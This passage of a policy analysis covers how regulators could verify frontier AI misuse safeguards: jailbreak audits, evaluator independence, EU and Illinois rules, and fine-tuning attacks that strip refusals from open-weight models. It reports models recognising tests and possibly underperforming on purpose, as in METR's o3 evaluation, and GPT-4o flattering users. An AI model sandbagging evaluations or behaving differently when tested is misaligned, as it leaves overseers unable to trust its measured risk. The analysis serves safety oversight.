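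A regulator can't forbid such changes, because developers need to repair weaknesses quickly. It could require them to keep a dated record of every change and rerun a short set of attacks after each one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions under which their findings hold, so that the findings lapse automatically when the conditions change. They also suggest recording statistical signatures of a model's answers to help auditors tell whether customers are getting the model they audited.

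### Testers with special accounts

Testing a filter is faster if the developer lifts the usual limits on messages and promises not to close the testers' accounts. But a tester with such an account can't find out whether the developer would have noticed the attack. A dishonest developer could also apply stricter filters to accounts it knew belonged to testers, much as Volkswagen cheated its emissions tests.

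The checker therefore needs to run two campaigns. In one, testers with privileged accounts look for weaknesses in the filter. In the other, undercover testers open ordinary accounts and see how long the accounts stay open. Undercover testers would break the developer's terms of use and might look like criminals, so they need legal protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice.

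The EU Code slightly complicates the undercover test. It forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission, which stops a developer from training its filter on the test. But account monitoring consists largely of storing and analysing what users write, so evaluators who want to test it would have to give permission in advance, preferably without revealing which accounts are theirs.

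### Models that recognise a test

Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that recognised a jailbreak test might refuse more firmly than it would with a real attacker, making its safeguards look stronger than they are. If a model deliberately did badly in a test of its biology skills, the developer might conclude that the model needed weaker safeguards.

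When the research group METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. METR said its set-up was not robust to this and it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Evaluators who can read the model's reasoning or measure its internal activity have a better chance of detecting deliberate underperformance. Evaluators can also make the test look more like ordinary use, for example by spreading an attack over several days of otherwise routine conversation.

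Separate filters are probably less prone to test recognition than the model itself, since they only classify text. A checker worried about this might therefore give more weight to the filters' results than to the model's own refusals.

### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Researchers normally publish their methods so that others can repeat their work, but a full account of a successful jailbreak would also let attackers repeat the attack. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. Researchers would publish evidence when that is safe and show it to a confidential panel when it isn't. If the panel can't see the evidence either, the claim could serve as background but couldn't support a conclusion that a model is safe enough to release.

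A regulator could adopt the same rule. The developer would show the attacks to cleared experts and publish the version tested, the dates, the testers' skill and hours, the definition of success and the result. Companies do not yet meet this standard. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and outside bodies evaluated the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure they could observe, but they note that Anthropic redacted key sections and that outsiders couldn't reproduce the main safety claims.

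### External evaluators in the EU

The EU Code requires most developers of models with systemic risk to have independent external evaluators test the models, in addition to running their own tests. Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, these evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, experience of evaluating models, and good information security. The developer must give them adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

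A developer can skip the external evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This second exception is understandable. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist non-profits and government institutes probably employ only a few hundred people who work full-time on assessing frontier AI. But a developer could offer poor pay or an impossible schedule and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office would have to decide whether the search was genuine.

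The European AI Office is working on criteria for external evaluators, which should help. In July 2026 it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need suitable skills and independence from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. If the AI Office kept a list of evaluators with good scores, a developer that claimed to have found no suitable evaluator would have to explain why it hadn't hired one from the list. The AI Office has also organised a workshop on "embedded evaluations", presumably meaning tests by outsiders who work inside the company.

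### The AI Office's own tests

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The detailed rules on access to models and the choice of experts took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). This power matters most when a developer's external evaluator has had too little access or seems too friendly to the developer.

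The draft rules of March 2026 listed extensive forms of access, including to source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that runs it (Digital Watch, *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*). They would also have let the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that might track the Commission's tests. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed both provisions and asked for explicit access to the model with and without its safeguards. With both versions, the Commission could compare what an attacker can extract from the safeguarded model with what the model can provide without safeguards.

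Uuk was less satisfied with the draft's test of independence, which covered experts' ties to the industry over the previous 12 months. The European Medicines Agency excludes experts who have worked for a drug company in the previous three years. A similar rule for AI would exclude many of the people who know how these safeguards work. Uuk therefore suggested letting experts come straight from developers until August 2028 and applying stricter rules after that. He also wanted to bar experts from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after their appointment, since someone who hopes to be hired may write a more favorable report.

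The draft contained no duty to publish the results of an evaluation. Uuk recommended a redacted summary.

### Illinois's annual audits

California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois will require an annual independent audit starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

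Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor will decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, assess its internal controls and identify any material deviations. The auditor will mainly be checking claims about process. An auditor could catch a developer that did less testing than it promised, but a developer that made a weak promise and kept it could still pass.

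According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. If that summary says "the auditor identified areas for improvement", readers won't know whether the auditor found a missing signature or an unmonitored product.

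The auditor must follow "generally accepted" auditing standards. Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but AI auditors are still writing theirs. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that these auditors had about a year and a half after the law was adopted to build the expertise it requires.

### Who pays the auditor

Illinois bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and developers may not tie an auditor's pay to the audit's result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. But the developer still hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract.

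A pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how inaccurate audits can be when companies hire their own auditors. Gujarat required certain factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, and published the results in 2013. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%.

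In the reformed group, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later received bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the regulator made several changes at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment. But it shows that auditors had been reporting what their clients wanted, even though they could measure the pollution accurately.

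The temptation to be lenient could be stronger for AI auditors. A Gujarat auditor who lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others, but only a few companies develop the most advanced models. Jailbreak tests also depend more on judgement than smoke measurements do, so a lenient auditor would be harder to catch. Illinois could copy Gujarat by collecting fees from developers, assigning the auditors itself and paying a second team to repeat a few tests. Brundage and colleagues also mention having auditors paid by insurers, who would lose money if an auditor overlooked a serious weakness.

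### Government testers and deeper audits

Government institutes often depend on developers for access, though not for funding. In June 2026, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff to help with the tests. It also said that CAISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A short statement from CAISI itself, giving the hours spent and the definition of success, would have been better evidence than Anthropic's account of the verdict.

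Outside testers have had limited access even under the most cooperative arrangements. According to Brundage and colleagues, testers have sometimes received documents, the model's reasoning, versions trained to help without refusing, and in one case a staff interview. Testers also know they could lose access to the next model if their report is hostile, so even an unpaid tester may soften its conclusions.

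Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, so that readers can tell how much a favourable report is worth.

| Level | Time | Main access | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Possible now |
| 2 | At least several months | Partial view of the model's workings, test logs, past incidents and staff interviews | Expected in 2026 |
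| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models and authority to examine any concern | Not yet possible |
| 4 | Continuous | Enough knowledge of systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet possible |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second, in the near term, for the companies closest to the state of the art. A first-level auditor could attack the chatbot to see how the filter performs. A second-level auditor could also repeat some of the developer's tests and check whether the results match.

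At both levels, the auditor is more likely to catch an honest mistake than a deliberate lie. An auditor who reads 200 hours of test logs will notice if 50 hours are missing, but may not notice if someone invented them. A regulator that relied on a second-level audit would therefore still need whistleblower protections and penalties for false records.

### Whether process claims are easier to check

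It takes far less work to show that a safeguard is weak than to confirm that it is strong. A tester with an ordinary account can show weakness without the developer's cooperation, and FAR.AI needed few resources to find universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 once it had the tools. Confirming strength requires skilled people to try to break the safeguard for a long time and fail, and the result may no longer hold after the next update.

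The difficulty is almost reversed for process claims. An auditor with access to the records can confirm fairly easily that a company tested its filter for 200 hours, and the fact stays true after the filter changes, but someone outside the company can hardly disprove it. To confirm that the company tested the filter *competently*, the auditor needs much the same expertise as a tester, which removes most of that ease. A claim that the remaining risk is acceptable takes the most work to examine, and even a thorough checker can only say whether the argument is reasonable.

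A regulator can use a short attack to check a developer's claim about much longer testing. Suppose the developer says its testers found nothing in 200 hours, and an outside expert of similar skill finds a universal jailbreak in two. If the jailbreak was equally likely to turn up in any of the 202 hours, there was only about a 1% chance that it would first appear in the last two. Someone may have published a new technique in the meantime, or the developer may have loosened its filter after the test. Otherwise, the testing was probably done poorly or never happened, and the regulator can ask for the records of those 200 hours.

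## Requirements for models with downloadable weights

Checking a developer's testing records is useful partly because the developer can still act on the results. It can repair the filter, close accounts or take the chatbot offline. None of these measures works for an open-weight model, whose weights (parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. If so, a dangerous ability that first appears behind strong filters could be available without filters about a year later.

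### What the developer gives up on release

People who run their own copy of a model can leave out the filter. They also don't need an account, so the developer has nothing to monitor or close. Refusal training is part of the model itself, but fine-tuning (further training) can undo it.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals survive tampering in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five whose makers had tried to protect them against it. They ran nine kinds of attack on each model. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that has lost much of its general knowledge is of little use to an attacker. On a scale from 0 to 1 for harmful answers, every model scored above 0.74 under the worst attack. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion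 parameters, gave similar results.

The team also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full-strength attacks. Even fine-tuning on harmless material weakened refusals. One defended model held out somewhat better, but it had lost more than half of its general knowledge score before it was attacked. The leading open-weight models are much larger than most of those in the study, so the evidence about them is indirect. But Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field, with inventors often reporting that their defences survive thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while independent testers usually break them within several hundred.

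The developer also can't withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. With its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could stop offering downloads but couldn't recall existing copies. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

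### How each kind of rule changes

A developer could comply with a rule requiring a filter by publishing one alongside the weights, but attackers would delete it. A limit on the jailbreak success rate would offer almost as little protection, since an attacker who can remove the model's refusals doesn't need a jailbreak.

A harm target can still apply to a model with downloadable weights, but the developer has fewer ways to meet it. In the earlier example, 30% of the 20 attackers got past the safeguards, and the model added 0.06 attacks a year. If the developer publishes the weights, it should assume that all 20 can get past them, which raises the figure to 0.2. To bring it back to 0.06, the developer would have to limit the model's capabilities so that it adds only 0.3 percentage points to each attacker's chance of success, instead of 1.

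The risk also lasts longer when a model's weights are downloadable. If a developer discovers after three months that its hosted model adds 0.2 attacks a year, it can withdraw the model, which will have added about 0.05 attacks by then. A model with downloadable weights keeps adding to the risk for as long as people use it, and its users may find ways to make it more capable.

Under a process duty, the developer of a hosted model repeatedly tests and repairs it. The developer of an open-weight model has to do nearly all of this before releasing the weights, because release is irreversible. Afterwards it can still monitor public forums and software repositories for misuse, as the Code suggests, but it can do little more than warn people. The extra 15 business days that the Code can allow for the full Model Report are therefore a problem for open-weight models. The AI Office can respond to a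 worrying report on a hosted chatbot by demanding a better filter, but a report on published weights may arrive after the harm has occurred.

Disclosure duties change least, and verification becomes easier in one respect because a regulator can download the model without the developer's permission and test a copy that will not change. Anyone can repeat the test years later. By then, a regulator could still fine the developer over a failed test, but the developer could not repair the copies already downloaded.

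### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Because attackers can undo a model's refusals, a developer might try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material relevant to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen", which came to about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

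The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general knowledge, but no better than chance on one of the two tests of threat-related biology. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the filtered-out subject, more than ten times as many as the best defences that developers add after training.

A filtered model could still use a scientific passage that someone gave it, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model. Adding a second defence made the models less willing to use such passages, but no combination resisted every attack the team tried. The tests used multiple-choice questions about harmless related knowledge, and answering those is very different from making a weapon.

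Ten thousand steps are cheap to run. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. Getting the data may be the main obstacle. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the research dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make, and really dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

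Even a cost of $200,000 would protect the public less than it seems to, because only one person has to pay it and can then publish the altered model for everyone else to use for free. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A regulator should therefore compare the cost of tampering with the budget of the richest group that might share the result, not with the hypothetical pair of biologists' €20,000.

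Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. These models speed up biotechnology, but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Filtering worked better as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Biologists share protein sequences in public databases, so lack of data is a weaker obstacle here.

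Current law may not cover such models at all. Training the largest took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act's duties on systemic risk cover only general-purpose models.

Filtering may work better in larger language models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters after removing individual words and word fragments, rather than whole documents, from the training text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A model trained on unfiltered text could match their largest filtered model's grasp of medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. Both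 methods became more effective as the models grew, but this trend may not continue up to the size of today's leading models.

Researchers are also trying to use the dangerous text instead of discarding it. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether periodically suppressing a subject during the main training makes that subject harder to teach the model later. Another approach concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can remove before release. The developer could keep the complete version for trusted users.

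These methods work better for precise scientific knowledge than for hacking. The skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to defend it, so Casper and colleagues treat filtering for cyber misuse as an open question. Removing everything useful to a criminal hacker might also leave a model unable to find bugs.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes this work, which assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It did not release the altered versions.

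The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, the two scored about the same. In hacking, gpt-oss scored lower than o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated break-ins without hints.

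According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the tests. The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's advance, since Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training.

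This test is a much better basis for a release decision than a refusal test on the original model, because it measures something close to what attackers will have. A regulator could require it and specify the attacker's budget, so that developers can't each assume a small one. But the result is only a lower bound, because Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and simple tools, and someone with better ones might get more out of the model. A small developer without OpenAI's expertise would run a weaker test and get a more reassuring result, so a government laboratory might have to run it instead. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

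The gpt-oss work also suggests that a law should not simply require developers to filter their training data. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Of the two filtering efforts, only the one in *Deep Ignorance* produced a model with clearly less knowledge of the filtered material. A law would have to require tests of the finished model's knowledge, including after tampering.

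### The open-source exemption and the Code

The AI Act exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for this exemption, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The exemption therefore makes little difference to misuse safeguards, because the duty to reduce systemic risk applies only to those models.

The European Commission's Code requires safeguards to be robust enough given the model's "release and distribution strategy", and it names fine-tuning attacks alongside jailbreaks. It also lists the ease of removing a model's safeguards as a source of risk. The evidence from *TamperBench* suggests that refusal training alone can't meet this standard for published weights if the model would be dangerous without it. The company with the Tier 2 chatbot, which was acceptable only with its safeguards, could sell access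 to the chatbot but not publish its weights.

The Code suggests keeping the parameters private at first, as an intermediate step. A few months of hosted use would show the developer what people try to do with the model and give outside testers time to examine it. The developer would still need something like OpenAI's test to find out what an attacker could do with a modified copy.

A signatory's duty to protect a model from theft ends when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them. The European Commission also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of a published one, so one company's release can end this duty for many of its competitors' models. The Code doesn't cover a model that is worse than the published one at most things but better at biology. Denying the exemption would be safer in that case.

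### People who modify a published model

Attackers will want the version of a model that someone has downloaded, stripped of its refusals and shared. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, the person who modified the model generally becomes a provider with duties of their own only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The heaviest fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. The threshold is therefore about 600 times too high to cover it.

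A lower threshold would cover thousands of hobbyists and small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, many of whom could not afford a systemic risk assessment. Prohibiting people from knowingly distributing a version altered to help with weapons, regardless of how much computing the alteration used, would be more practical. Hosting sites could then remove such versions when someone reports them. But Casper and colleagues note that these sites already struggle to find models that break their own rules, and copies would survive elsewhere.

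California's SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, so a large developer's usual duties apply. A person who makes a small modification would not become a frontier developer, because that status depends on how much computing the person used. The incident-reporting rules are poorly suited to open-weight models. One reportable incident is *unauthorised* access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but nobody needs authorisation to download published weights. A death caused with a published model would have to be reportable on other grounds, for instance as a catastrophic risk that had materialised.

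### One standard or two

The simplest argument for a common harm standard is that an attack is equally bad whether the attacker used a hosted model or a downloaded one. But under a common limit of 0.06 extra attacks a year, a developer could not publish any model that raised those 20 attackers' chance of success by more than 0.3 percentage points. As models improve, this limit could effectively ban publishing the best ones, unless filtering or some other method durably removed the dangerous knowledge.

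Suppose the regulator instead allowed open-weight models to add 0.2 attacks a year. A company whose filter was too weak to keep its hosted chatbot under the limit of 0.06 could then comply by publishing the model's weights. It would also save the cost of monitoring accounts, so the lighter standard would encourage it to expose the public to more risk.

Supporters of open weights argue, with good reason, that companies and governments can adapt a published model without depending on a few developers, and that a ban would strengthen those developers' position. A strict European rule might achieve little if companies elsewhere kept publishing. The Commission could order a foreign model off the EU market, but Europeans could still find copies. This seriously limits what one government can do, but it is a weaker argument for permitting a release that would give attackers something new. Few organisations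 can train the most capable models, so a delay by even one of them may leave more time to prepare defences.

Research is a stronger argument for releasing weights. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Hossain and colleagues could run their tampering tests because they had the weights, and no company could cut off their access over an unwelcome result. The Code counts publishing the weights as one way to give outside evaluators access. Vetted researchers could do much of the same work on a private model, but they would need the developer's permission.

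Developers also compare a new model with those already public. If attackers can already download something equally capable, blocking the new model deprives researchers of it and protects almost nobody. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning for gpt-oss. But Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that risk can build up over successive releases, and want developers to consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds.

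Both legal regimes restrict the comparison. The Code allows less testing for a model that is no more capable or risky than a reference model, but the reference model must have completed the Code's assessment or have been on the market before July 2025. Under SB 53, a developer can discount dangerous information that is already public only if it is available from a source other than an AI model, so its availability from a rival's open-weight model is not enough.

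For biological weapons, a common limit seems the better choice, provided that the developer measures the risk from a modified copy and compares it with a fixed baseline. Most models contain little knowledge about weapons, so developers could still publish them. The AI Office would need to see the worst-case test perhaps 30 business days before publication and be able to object. The six-week wait would be a fairly small burden on the developer of a safe model, while an objection after publication would not affect copies people had already downloaded.
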